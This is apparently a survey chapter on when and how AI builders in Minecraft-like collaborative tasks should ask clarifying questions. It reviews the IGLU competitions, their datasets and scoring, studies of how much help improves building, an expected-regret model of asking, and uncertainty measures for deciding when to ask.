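The proposal for 2021 had three tasks. Entrants could write an architect, a silent builder that follows instructions but cannot ask questions, or an interactive builder that can question the architect when unsure. For the third task, the organisers sketched a system in which the builder generates questions and a trained architect program answers them. They planned to use the same block-based scores as for the silent builder, so a question would have earned points only if it led to better building.

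This third task never ran. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* that they left it for future competitions "due to difficulty". The proposal had already warned that the task might attract less attention than the other two.

The organisers also collected new games between people. The 2022 report lists 47 completed games with 871 utterances, of which 126 (14.5%) were clarifying questions, or 2.7 per game. The median game took 59 minutes, compared with an average of eight and a half minutes in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, but the two figures measure different things. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the players did not have to be online at the same time and that several people could take turns on one structure. A builder's question could go unanswered for a long time, and someone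 else might then do the building.

*IDAT* also counts 126 questions in these games, but its other figures differ. It reports 127 completed games, a median of 16 minutes and 811 instructions. It gives an average of two questions per game, although 126 questions in 127 games is about one per game. The total number of questions is therefore more reliable than the rate per game.

#### Results in 2021

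In the architect task, a program received the target structure and the record of a human game up to a point where the architect spoke, and had to write the architect's next message. The organisers compared this message with the human's, using BLEU (a measure of shared word sequences) and the overlap in important words such as colours. No team beat the organisers' baseline. A good instruction can score poorly on these measures if its wording differs from the human's. The measures also cannot show whether an architect's answer helps, because no builder acts on the message.

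A silent builder read the conversation from a human game and tried to reproduce what the players had built. It moved through a Minecraft-like world, placing and breaking blocks one at a time. The winning team, Hybrid Intelligence, had a completion rate of 0.365 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of NeuroAI with 0.34.

The winner was an improved random agent. It picked out the colours mentioned in the chat and usually chose from them when it switched blocks, but otherwise acted at random. NeuroAI came second, even though it had trained one model to predict the target from the conversation and another to build it.

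The scoring helps to explain this. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *IGLU 2022* that the 2021 score used the best moment in each attempt, which favoured random behaviour. An agent that kept adding and removing blocks would sometimes get a few of them right, and its later mistakes did not count against it. In 2022, the organisers scored the final structure.

Three people also judged the two best builders by watching pairs of videos of the agents responding to the same instruction, without knowing which agent was which. On average, 88% of their votes went to Hybrid Intelligence. The proposal had planned for people to play with the agents live. Judges watching videos can compare how agents carry out an instruction, but they cannot correct an agent or answer its questions.

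### 2022: collecting instructions and questions

For 2022, the organisers replaced the three tasks with two tracks. Entrants in the language track had to decide whether an instruction needed clarification and, if it did, choose a question. Entrants in the building track had to carry out clear instructions.

The language track needed many more examples, and two-player games were slow to collect, so the organisers broke the game into single turns. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The first worker received a half-built structure from one of the 2021 games, changed it freely for one minute and wrote an instruction that would let someone else repeat the changes. A second worker read the instruction and either carried it out or marked it unclear and wrote a question.

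*Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reports 8,136 instructions from this process. Workers marked 1,056 of them (13.0%) as unclear. Most of their questions were about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which existing blocks to change. For example, one worker read "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally" and asked, "Which color blocks?"

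The 13% does not measure how often people are unclear in ordinary play. The instructions averaged 18 words, more than twice as long as the architects' messages in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The organisers also removed very short instructions, and *IDAT* gives the limit as five words. That would exclude a message like "add two more blocks", which leaves out the colour and the position.

The second worker also had less context than a builder in a real game. They saw the existing blocks but not the conversation that had led to them, so they could not reuse the last colour someone had mentioned. An instruction that was unclear on its own might have been clear to someone who had read the earlier messages.

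The procedure ended with the question, so the first worker never replied and the second worker never built the structure. But the data often contain the answer, because they include the first worker's changes. If that worker placed four orange blocks, the answer to "Which color blocks?" is orange.

#### How far people agreed

In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, each unclear instruction had only one builder, so nobody could check whether another person would have asked at the same point. Mohanty and colleagues made this check for 100 randomly chosen IGLU instructions and found only "fair" agreement, on a standard scale, among three annotators. They add that people who find the same instruction unclear may ask about different things.

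This limits how well any program can predict the labels. If two careful people disagree about whether an instruction is clear, a program that matches one of them will be wrong according to the other. The check does not show which of them would have built the right structure.

### Scoring the decision to ask

The test set had 1,293 instructions, of which 1,129 were clear and 164 unclear. A program that never asked a question would be right 87% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the organisers calculated one F1 score for the clear instructions and another for the unclear ones, then averaged the two. Such a program would score 0.93 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.47.

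The organisers' baseline was BERT, a language model from 2018, which they trained further on the instructions. It scored 0.732. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, a retrospective on the 2022 competition, list these results for the three winning teams:

| Team | When to ask (F1) | Which question (MRR@20) |
|---|---|---|
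| craftsmanfly | 0.751 | 0.596 |
| try1try | 0.766 | 0.592 |
| FelipeB | 0.761 | 0.550 |
| Baseline | 0.732 | 0.341 |

The published scores do not show how many unclear instructions each program found, but an example gives a rough idea. Suppose a program marks 164 instructions as unclear, as many as the workers did, and the workers marked 95 of the same ones. The program misses 69 unclear instructions and marks 69 clear ones as unclear. It would score 0.76, close to the winners' scores. In this example, the difference between 0.751 and 0.766 amounts to about four instructions.

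craftsmanfly won overall despite having the lowest F1 of the three, because of how the organisers combined the two tasks. They sorted the F1 scores into ranges, one of which ran from 0.75 to 0.85, and teams in the same range competed only on their choice of question. A team that reached 0.75 gained nothing from a better F1 unless it could get to 0.85. This may be one reason the leading scores were so close, although disagreement among the workers could have had the same effect.

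### Scoring the choice of question

In the second language task, a program received an unclear instruction and a pool of questions that workers had written about various instructions. It had to order the questions so that the one written for that instruction ranked as high as possible.

The measure, mean reciprocal rank (MRR), gives 1 point if the program ranks the right question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, averaged over all the instructions. The "@20" means that a question ranked below 20th place scores nothing. The best score, 0.596, means that the program ranked the right question first for between about 19% and 60% of the instructions. The lower figure applies if the right question came second in all the other cases.

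The 2022 plan had called for programs to write their own questions. In *IDAT*, Mohanty and colleagues explain that writing a suitable question is harder than finding one in a pool, and that rankings are easier to evaluate because an instruction can have several good questions. However, the ranking score still accepts only the question that one worker wrote for the instruction, so a program that ranks an equally useful question about colour first loses half a point or more.

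The pool also allows shortcuts. *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that removes any question mentioning a colour that appears in neither the instruction nor the structure. This helps to find the right question among those written about other structures, but it would not help a builder write its own.

### One entry in detail

*When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes a language track entry that adapted the model Shi, Feng and Lipani had trained on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The entry came third on F1 with a score of 0.757.

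The model has the same basic design as before, but BERT now processes the text, and the numbers for each cell no longer mark recent moves.

The new model has to decide only whether the instruction needs a question. After cross-attention, the numbers for each word also reflect the related parts of the grid. The model averages these numbers over all the words to get a list u, then uses a list of learned weights w to calculate

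P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · u)).

P is always between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when w · u is 0 and about 0.88 when w · u is 2. The grid affects the decision only through its effect on the words.

#### Which cues helped

Access to the grid should help when a description might fit several blocks. In the data, one worker who was told to remove "the rightmost purple block" asked which of the rightmost blocks to remove. This ambiguity can't be detected from the text alone, because the same words would be clear if the structure had only one such block.

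But the gain from the grid was small. The BERT baseline scored 0.732, only 0.025 less than the entry by Shi and colleagues. Mohanty and colleagues also describe a simpler method that scored 0.761. It puts a short description of the structure before the instruction, with sentences like "At level 0, there are 3 green blocks." The description gives the number of blocks of each colour at each level, but not their positions within it, so it doesn't show which purple block is furthest to the right.

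The simpler method did at least as well without this information, so the models probably gained little from working out which blocks a phrase could refer to. They may have relied more on whether an instruction left out a colour or number, which is often clear from the text. The comparison is only suggestive, because the developers may also have trained the methods differently.

#### Finding a question by its words

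For the ranking task, Shi and colleagues got their best result from BM25, a standard search method that predates modern language models. BM25 scores a question by the words it shares with the instruction, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the question's length. They tuned its two settings, converted all the text to lower case and removed punctuation.

They also added a rule for questions that shared no words with the instruction. BM25 gives all of these a score of zero, so the rule ranks the shortest first. They reasoned that short questions tend to be general and therefore fit more instructions. With these changes, the method scored 0.388, compared with 0.341 for the organisers' version of BM25.

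Neural networks trained on general search data did worse. A model that compared the meanings of the instruction and the question scored 0.222. Reordering its results with a second model raised the score to 0.280, and reordering BM25's results with the same kind of model gave 0.306. The best score, 0.596, came from a method that trained a language model on IGLU instructions, each paired with its real question and some unrelated ones.

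Word matching does not reliably show what an instruction leaves out. The question "Which color blocks?" shares only the word "blocks" with the instruction about the highest block, because the worker was asking for a color that the instruction did not specify. Word matching works better for questions about something the architect did mention, such as "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?"

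### The building track and its human evaluation

A builder in the other track started with a partly built structure and received the next instructions from a conversation, with the earlier ones as context. It saw the world in first person. Six of its 14 basic actions selected a colour, and the rest let it move around, place or break a block, or do nothing. It could also turn its view and end the attempt, but it could not send messages.

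The winning team, Happy Iglu, had an F1 of 0.254, followed by FelipeB with 0.178, Chuang with 0.156 and the organisers' baseline with 0.150. These scores are not comparable with the best model's 53 out of 100 on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, because that model only had to identify the right cells, while the IGLU builders also had to walk there and place the blocks.

An experiment in the competition plan shows how difficult the building itself was. Kiseleva and colleagues gave an agent the exact target grid, so it did not have to understand any language. It succeeded in almost 90% of single-block steps but completed only 25% of the structures. If each block independently has a 90% chance of success, a 13-block structure will be correct about a quarter of the time. An agent like this will often fail to complete the structure even after a perfect answer to its clarifying question.

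#### People playing with the builders

The 2022 retrospective reports only automatic scores. The human evaluation of these builders appeared in *IDAT*, which introduced Greenlands, a platform where a person can play as architect with an artificial builder. The person types an instruction and ends the turn. The builder receives the current structure and the full chat, and acts until it stops or runs out of steps. The person can correct the builder in the next turn, and the game ends when the person declares the structure finished or gives up.

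In each of 45 assignments, a participant played the same task with two builders, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one.

| Builder | Automatic F1 | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Agent (Happy Iglu) | 0.254 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| MHB-Pegasus (FelipeB) | 0.178 | 13 of 32 (41%) |

The evidence that people's preferences correlate with the automatic scores is weak. Mohanty and colleagues see a correlation, though they warn that the results may not generalise. However, the baseline had the lowest automatic score but beat MHB-Pegasus in 9 of their 15 direct comparisons. Brain Agent won 17 of its 30 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance if people had no preference.

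The comments are more informative. None of the builders completed the tasks or met people's expectations. They often partly followed the first few instructions, then stopped responding or acted at random. One participant wanted three blue blocks and got them, but facing the wrong way. When the participant asked for a correction, the builder began placing and destroying blocks at random.

In Greenlands, the builders received feedback from a person during the game, which the competition tracks had not provided. Greenlands also carries chat between the person and the builder's program, which might allow a future builder to ask questions. The study showed that its three builders made poor use of corrections, but because they could only act, it did not test how they would have used answers.

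### Whether any entry had to ask and then build

AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022 IGLU Challenge*, the page where teams entered the competition, illustrates the goal with two examples. In one, the architect's instruction is clear and the builder places a block. In the other, the builder asks a clarifying question and then proceeds. No part of either competition scored entries on this full sequence of asking and then proceeding.

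| Task | What the entry produced | What the organisers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Architect, 2021 | The next message | A human architect's message |
| Silent builder, 2021 | Blocks | The target structure |
| When to ask, 2022 | "Clear" or "unclear" | One worker's judgement |
| Which question, 2022 | A ranked list of questions | The question that worker wrote |
| Builder, 2022 | Blocks | The target structure |

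The two language tasks were not fully connected either. The ranking test used instructions that people had already marked unclear, so a program could rank questions well for an instruction it would never have asked about. The team FelipeB won a place in both tracks but did not have to show that its questions improved its building.

Like the models trained on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, the builders could at most use answers to questions that human players had asked.

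#### The case for the split

The organisers wanted to study each part separately before combining them. This seems sensible, since the best builder had an F1 of only 0.254. A combined score would mostly have measured building skill, and other errors could easily have hidden the effect of a good question. The separate scores also showed that programs were better at judging whether an instruction was clear than at carrying it out.

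The split also made the competition easier to enter, because teams could work on questions without training an agent to move through a three-dimensional world. The 2021 builder task had 37 registered participants and 96 submissions. In 2022, 398 people in 54 teams took part, and the language track alone received 696 submissions. Kiseleva and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to their efforts to lower the barrier to entry, which also included a faster environment and a better baseline for the building track.

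#### What the split left untested

As a result, nobody learned whether a better score for asking leads to better structures. The improvement from 0.732 to 0.766 could have prevented many wrong guesses or almost none, depending on which instructions the program flagged and what the builder would have done without an answer.

The separate tracks also meant that an instruction's clarity was judged without considering the builder. Under the decision rule described earlier, a builder that is good at inferring a missing colour should ask less often than one that picks colours at random, even when both receive the same instruction. In the language track, however, the correct decision was the same for every builder. The score also ignored the architect's time, so it could not be used to determine how many unnecessary questions would be acceptable to avoid one mistake.

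The organisers hoped that teams could later combine good solutions from the two tracks into one system. Mohanty and colleagues also wrote that the data could be used to evaluate "the whole pipeline all at once", meaning deciding when to ask and choosing the question, but not the building that follows.

The organisers could have run a modest version of the missing test without a skilled artificial builder. They could have taken the 164 unclear instructions in the test set, worked out the answers from the first workers' changes and asked new workers to build the structures. Some would have received the original instruction and the answer to the program's chosen question, and others only the instruction. Comparing their structures would have shown how much the questions helped. Other researchers later gave artificial builders in the IGLU task extra help, and used its data to test whether a model's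 uncertainty can indicate when to ask.

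## What an answer is worth to the builder and costs the architect

Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, examined how much better a builder does with extra information, a question the IGLU competitions had left open. Using games from the IGLU data, they compared an artificial builder's work with and without such information, which they call help.

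The builder was BART-base, a small language model from 2019. It read the conversation and a text description of the grid, then wrote where the next blocks should go, in phrases like "2 left 1 up 3 higher". It did not have to choose colours or move through the world.

### Four kinds of help

A program, not a person, supplied the help. It looked up the correct blocks for each step, inserted them into a template sentence, and added that sentence to the end of the architect's instruction. The builder trained on instructions with such sentences attached, and the test used different wording.

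| Help | Example | Reward (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.26 | 12.6 |
| Region | "Place the block in the top left region." | 1.39 | 11.6 |
| Number of blocks | "You should place 3 blocks." | 1.32 | 18.9 |
| Direction | "Place the block more to the right" | 1.66 | 11.7 |
| Number of mistakes | "2 blocks are wrong." | 1.46 | 16.2 |

The program could give the first two kinds before the builder did anything. To give the direction or the number of mistakes, it had to compare the builder's first attempt with the target.

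The reward measures how much of the builder's structure overlaps with the target. The correct answer averaged 3.4 blocks per step. All four kinds of help raised the reward, by between 5% (number of blocks) and 32% (direction). Mehta and colleagues report a gain of about 25% from giving the number of mistakes, but the gain calculated from their figures is 16%. The distance score, which also penalises placing the wrong number of blocks, got worse with both kinds of help that gave a number.

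The builder often failed to use the help it received. When the help was about the number of blocks, the builder followed it only 61% of the time. Mehta and colleagues add that accurate help sometimes made a bad prediction worse, because a model that had not understood the instruction might place its blocks at random within the right region.

Mehta and colleagues also trained separate models to guess the help, so that the builder wouldn't need a person to supply it. Mehta and Goldwasser (2019) had tried this in *Improving Natural Language Interaction with Robots Using Advice* to reduce the effort of supplying advice. The guessed directions were right only 30% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the four at random. Yet the builder's reward with them was 1.74, higher than with the correct directions. Mehta and colleagues suggest that wrong hints did little harm because they mostly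 came up where the builder was wrong anyway, while correct hints could require a large change that confused it. The 32% gain is weak evidence for the value of an architect's answer, because near-random directions produced a larger one.

### How the builder decided to ask

In the last experiment, the builder received help only if it asked. It first predicted the blocks without help, then again using its own guess at each kind of help. If a guess increased the number of predicted blocks by more than a set threshold, the builder counted as confused and asked a ready-made question about that kind of help, such as "What quadrant should the block be placed in?" The program then gave the correct answer.

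This raised the reward only from 1.26 to 1.29. Scores varied widely across the 1,238 test items, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Mehta and colleagues do not report how often the builder asked, so the gain per question is unknown.

The test for confusion misses many kinds of doubt. If a hint moves four blocks from the left side to the right, the number of blocks stays the same, so the builder does not ask. The builder could not ask about colour either, although colour was one of the main things IGLU workers asked about.

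### Why a busy person's answers would help less

The gains from these kinds of help are an upper estimate of what a real architect would bring. The program had access to the target and always gave correct answers immediately, in sentences much like the ones the builder was trained on. A person would have to compare the built structure with the target by eye at every step to say which direction to move or how many blocks were wrong. A busy architect might do this late, carelessly or not at all.

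People also phrase the same hint in different ways. When Mehta and colleagues had ChatGPT match reworded hints to the intended region, it matched 81% to 95% of them correctly for most regions. They did not test how the builder would have used the results.

Answers could be worth more than this estimate. "On top of the yellow one" gives more information than "top left", and a stronger builder could make better use of it. Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) found much larger gains in *How²*, which used a newer language model for Minecraft crafting, where an agent combines items according to recipes. The agent completed about 20% of tasks alone and 50% to 59% when it could ask a teacher how to do something. But the teacher was again a program with access to the solution, and the agent asked in more than 90% of tasks.

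Answers that gave exact moves between numbered slots led to the highest success rate, 58% on a set of tasks that often repeated, but this fell to 32% when the agent had to store the answers and reuse them. Answers that named the items and grouped the moves into subgoals were more useful to store, with success falling only from 56% to 46%.

### What the architect pays

Mehta and colleagues did not penalize requests for help, but in a real game the architect has to read the question and type an answer. Mohanty and colleagues report that clarifying questions in the IGLU data average 12 words, about four times the length of a builder's message in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. Neither dataset's published figures include how long architects took to answer, so the 12 seconds in the earlier green-row example is an assumption. Later building studies deduct points for questions or count the human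 player's actions, neither of which measures answering time.

The builder may also have to wait for an answer. In the IGLU games, Mohanty and colleagues let people work on other structures in the meantime, but they couldn't finish the original one until they got a reply.

The burden of an interruption is harder to measure in seconds. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots, measured it with three seven-point ratings, separate from its workload ratings. Neither the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus nor IGLU has comparable ratings from architects. In their drawing task, Testoni and Fernández limited the number of questions, which they acknowledge is a crude way to represent the burden that questions impose.

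People may also check the result less carefully after answering questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and half of them answered two questions before each recommendation. Those who answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39%. They were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations took their answers into account, so a better fit may explain some of this. An architect who has just answered "yellow" might look less closely at where the yellow blocks go, but the study did not involve building.

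#### Repairing wrong blocks

Wrong guesses take up the architect's time too. Thompson and colleagues found a recurring "correction triangle" in the Minecraft games, in which the builder places blocks, the architect corrects them, and the builder makes more moves that both follow the correction and repair the first ones.

*Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2020) measured how much vague instructions hindered human builders. A program played the architect and told paid participants how to build a bridge with two oddly shaped railings. The participants could not ask questions, and the program had them remove each wrong block before it continued.

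One group received only broad instructions like "build a railing". Those who finished the bridge took 275 seconds on average and made 36.9 mistakes, compared with 177 seconds and 18.5 mistakes for a group with block-by-block instructions. That is about 5 extra seconds for each extra mistake, and the figure for a small house is similar. This figure includes time spent puzzling over the instructions, so repairing a mistake took less than that. It also depends on immediate feedback, which a busy architect might not give.

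The program taught a third group to build the first railing block by block, then called the second one just a railing. This group finished the first railing in 44 seconds, while the group given broad instructions took 130. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what an answer to "What should the railing look like?" is worth. The explanation saved the builder about 85 seconds, but a program wrote it, so there is no matching figure for the architect's time.

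*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) used a different measure of effort, the amount of scrolling, in a simpler block game. After each instruction, the computer offered a ranked list of guesses, and the person scrolled down to the right one. This measures the work of correcting a guess but not the work of answering a question.

### The expected-regret model

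Tsvilodub and colleagues offer a model of how people weigh such costs. Their experiments used everyday scenarios, not Minecraft tasks. Let g be a goal the speaker might have, P(g) its probability, and U(g, r) the value of action r if that is the goal. The model first finds r\*, the best action available without asking, and calculates how much worse it could be than the ideal action for each goal:

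Regret(g, r\*) = maxᵣ U(g, r) − U(g, r\*)

Expected regret is the average over the possible goals:

ExpRegret(r\*) = Σ P(g) × Regret(g, r\*)

The simple rule from the start would have a person ask whenever this exceeds the cost of a question. The model replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(ExpRegret(r\*) − c)))

When expected regret equals c, the person asks half the time. The larger τ is, the more abruptly people switch from acting to asking.

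In the first experiment, 125 participants chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" They could list all the drinks, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one kind.

Participants asked more when the customer's preference was unclear, but only if the list was long. With a short list, they tended to deal with the doubt by naming every drink. The model reproduces this. It gives the right half of the list a value of 1, the wrong half 0, and the full list 1 minus the effort of reciting it. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated this effort at 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one, with τ = 3.60 and c = 0.18. Putting their average estimates into the formulas gives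 roughly these results:

| Preference | List | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Long | Name everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Fairly clear | Long | Name the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Unclear | Short | Name everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Fairly clear | Short | Name everything | 0.11 | 44% |

In the second experiment, where participants rated their responses to orders, the ratings for asking were about 4 points out of 100 higher when a mistake would be serious. Tsvilodub and colleagues also expected doubt to matter more in those cases. Going from no doubt to some doubt raised the ratings by 21 points when a mistake would be serious and by 19 when it would be minor, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. The evidence that the two factors reinforce each other therefore comes mainly from the bar scenes, where the drawback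 was a long answer rather than a wrong action.

Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted the model only to the first experiment. They did not vary the cost of asking, and they note that there is no obvious common scale for comparing wasted time with a door broken down by mistake.

### A block that others rest on

In a building game, questions and mistakes mostly use up time. Suppose a red tower stands on the grid and the architect types, "Put a green block next to it." The builder is 70% sure this means the right-hand side. Assume that a question and its answer take 12 seconds, a correction takes 6, and each block move takes 3. Each misplaced block takes two moves to fix, so repairing n blocks takes 6 + 6n seconds, including the correction.

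If the green block is the last one in the structure, a mistake wastes 12 seconds. The regret of choosing the right-hand side is 0 seconds if that was correct and 12 if it was not, so the expected regret is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 seconds, which is low enough that the builder should guess.

Now suppose the builder will stack eight more blocks on the green one before the architect looks. A wrong guess puts all nine in the wrong place, and moving them takes 60 seconds. The builder is as sure as before, but the expected regret is now 18 seconds, so asking is better. With these numbers, asking is better whenever a mistake would mean moving at least six blocks.

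The model predicts that people would switch more gradually. If 60 seconds counts as a loss of 1, the values fitted to the bar scenes give a 39% chance of asking about the single block and a 61% chance of asking about the stack. If 120 seconds counts as 1, the chances are 37% and 47%. The choice of scale is arbitrary, so these percentages only illustrate how the model behaves.

The builder may also have a third option: place the green block and pause for 4 seconds to see whether the architect objects. This takes 4 seconds if the guess is right and 16 if it is wrong, or 7.6 on average. A question takes 12 seconds, so the builder should pause rather than ask, even though eight more blocks will rest on this one. The pause works only while the architect is watching. If the architect is busy elsewhere, the best choice is again to ask before stacking, provided that the answer still takes only 12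 seconds.

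## Using the builder's own uncertainty to decide when to ask

To decide whether to ask a question or risk a mistake, a builder needs an estimate of how likely its best guess is to be wrong. Naszádi and colleagues proposed taking that estimate from the builder itself. They trained a builder only on instructions that people had acted on. It would then ask whenever its predictive uncertainty was high, meaning that it spread its probability widely over possible next actions.

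This method needs no example questions, unlike the classifier that Shi and colleagues trained on human questions. It also takes the builder's own abilities into account, which the IGLU language track did not.

The idea depends on ambiguous instructions being unlike anything in the training data. A builder trained only on instructions that people could carry out should be uncertain when given one they couldn't. But neural networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs, so Naszádi and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty appears. Their builder didn't ask questions itself. They ran it on recorded games and checked whether it was more uncertain where the human builder had asked a question than where the human had built.

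### Measuring uncertainty

The builder was T5-small, a small language model. It read the conversation and a text description of the grid, then wrote its moves in phrases like "put green 1 left and 2 before". A search procedure kept the five most probable sequences of moves. The researchers trained a group of ten of these models, called an ensemble, and averaged their probabilities. Five started from the published model and five from random values.

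Suppose the builder has to choose the colour of one block, and assigns green a probability of 0.9 and yellow 0.1. The negative log-likelihood of a choice is −log P, where P is the probability the builder assigned to it, so it is about 0.11 for green and 2.30 for yellow. When the right choice is known, this number serves as a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes. During a game the right choice isn't available, so the builder calculates the number for its own preferred sequence of moves. A high value means that even its best plan has a low probability.

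Entropy also takes the alternatives into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is 0.33 for the 0.9 and 0.1 above, and 0.69 for an even split, the highest value possible with two options. The builder can't list every possible sequence of moves, so it estimates the entropy from its five candidates:

H ≈ −Σ (w_b / L_b) log P(y_b)

Here P(y_b) is the probability of candidate b, L_b is its length, and w_b is a weight that is larger for more probable candidates. The weights add up to 1. Dividing by length stops a long plan from looking uncertain just because it contains more words. The researchers also calculated the entropy of each word and averaged the results.

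With an ensemble, they could measure disagreement too. They calculated how far each network's probabilities P_m were from the ensemble's average Q, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaged over the M networks:

D = (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ P_m(i) log(P_m(i) / Q(i))

If five networks give green a probability of 0.97 and the other five give yellow 0.97, the average is an even split and the disagreement D is 0.56. If all ten networks give each colour 0.5, the entropy of the average is the same but D is 0, because D does not measure uncertainty that all the networks share.

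### A game with two objects

Naszádi and colleagues measured how much averaging helped in the game where a listener hears one word and picks one of two objects. During training, the word always fitted only one object. The test added words that fitted both, such as "yellow" for a yellow circle and a yellow triangle.

A listener that gives each object a probability of 0.5 on such a word has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69. The single network's average loss was 1.71, and the ensemble's was 0.71.

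These losses correspond to very different levels of confidence. If a listener always gives its choice probability q and is right half the time, its average loss is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q). The single network's loss of 1.71 means a q of about 0.97, and a loss of 0.71 means about 0.59. The single network behaved roughly as if it gave 97% probability to choices that were right half the time.

Averaging helps because the networks were never trained to handle ambiguous words. Their answers for these words are more or less arbitrary and vary from network to network, so the errors partly cancel. On clear words the networks all agree, so the ensemble stays confident. Its loss on those words was 0.006, almost the same as the single network's 0.005.

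### The test on recorded games

The test on real dialogues used 1,827 points in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus where the human builder built and 177 where the builder asked about an instruction. A set of IGLU games added 584 points where the builder built and 83 where the builder asked.

The measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows what share of questioned instructions a builder would catch, and what share of the others it would wrongly flag, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen questioned instruction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen acted-on one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

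| Measure, from the ensemble | IGLU | Minecraft Dialogue Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over candidate sequences | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average entropy per word | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Negative log-likelihood of the best candidate | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gap between the two best candidates | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The best values on the two datasets were 0.63 and 0.65, but they came from different measures. Applying the best measure from one dataset to the other would have given 0.56 or 0.59. The best single network reached only 0.54 on IGLU and 0.59 on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus.

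A builder that relied on such a signal would ask far too often. Suppose the uncertainty scores for instructions that prompted questions and for those the builder acted on form two bell curves of equal width, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65. A threshold low enough to catch half of the 177 questions would also flag about 535 of the 1,827 other instructions, or about six for every question it caught. The classifier trained on human questions did much better, with results that correspond to an area of about 0.8, although its test included easier questions such as "What's next?"

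### Removing one word at a time

Naszádi and colleagues tested whether ambiguity affected the builder by editing clear IGLU instructions in one of three ways. They removed the colour, removed the number of blocks, or changed the colour in a reference to existing blocks, so that "the red ones" became "the purple ones". They compared the builder's uncertainty before and after each edit. The conversation and the grid stayed the same within each pair, so only the edit could explain a difference.

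| Edit | Pairs where uncertainty rose, general measures | Best targeted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 89–92% | 95% |
| Number removed | 78–79% | 88% |
| Reference corrupted | 66–72% | 83% |

Chance would be 50%. The targeted measures used only the part of the output where the researchers expected the builder to be uncertain, which was the colour words for a missing colour and, for a missing number, the point after each block where the builder had to decide whether to place another. The researchers picked the best of several measures after seeing the results, so the figures in the right-hand column are somewhat optimistic.

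Corrupting the references most clearly changed the builder's choice of colour, although Naszádi and colleagues had expected it to make the builder unsure where to put the first block. The builder had apparently learned to take colours from the blocks an instruction mentioned, and it may have relied on this contextual inference more than on finding the blocks.

The experiment shows that the builder reacts to missing information, but not that a question would be appropriate. A person given an instruction with the colour removed might have reused the previous colour without asking. The researchers checked that the edited instructions were still grammatical, but did not test whether people would have asked about them.

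### Why the signal gave no usable threshold

A builder in a game sees only one version of each instruction. It cannot compare its uncertainty with how uncertain it would have been if the architect had mentioned the colour, so it needs a threshold for asking that works for every instruction.

Suppose five clear instructions have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and removing a word from each adds 0.5. Every damaged instruction then has higher uncertainty than its original. But if we compare each damaged instruction with all five clear ones, the damaged one scores higher in only 15 of the 25 comparisons, so the area under the curve is 0.60. Naszádi and colleagues found the same pattern, with differences between instructions much larger than the effect of an edit.

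Most of these differences came from the length of the input, which combines the conversation so far with the description of the grid. Higher uncertainty was reasonable for very long inputs, because the builder performed worse on them. But entropy also rose with length among inputs of up to 250 tokens, even though F1 stayed almost constant in that range.

A fixed threshold would therefore make the builder ask too few questions at the start of a game and too many towards the end. If an early answer can also settle later instructions, the builder should instead ask more at the start. Comparing each instruction with others of similar length might help, but the study did not try this.

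Such a correction would have to be fitted to each model, because length can also have the opposite effect. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models guess a city from a series of clues. They sometimes replaced a clue with an exchange that added no information, in which the question was "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer was "Yes." After this exchange, one measure of confidence, the probability a model gave to its answer being true, rose by 12 percentage points for a small Llama model and by 15 for a large Qwen model.

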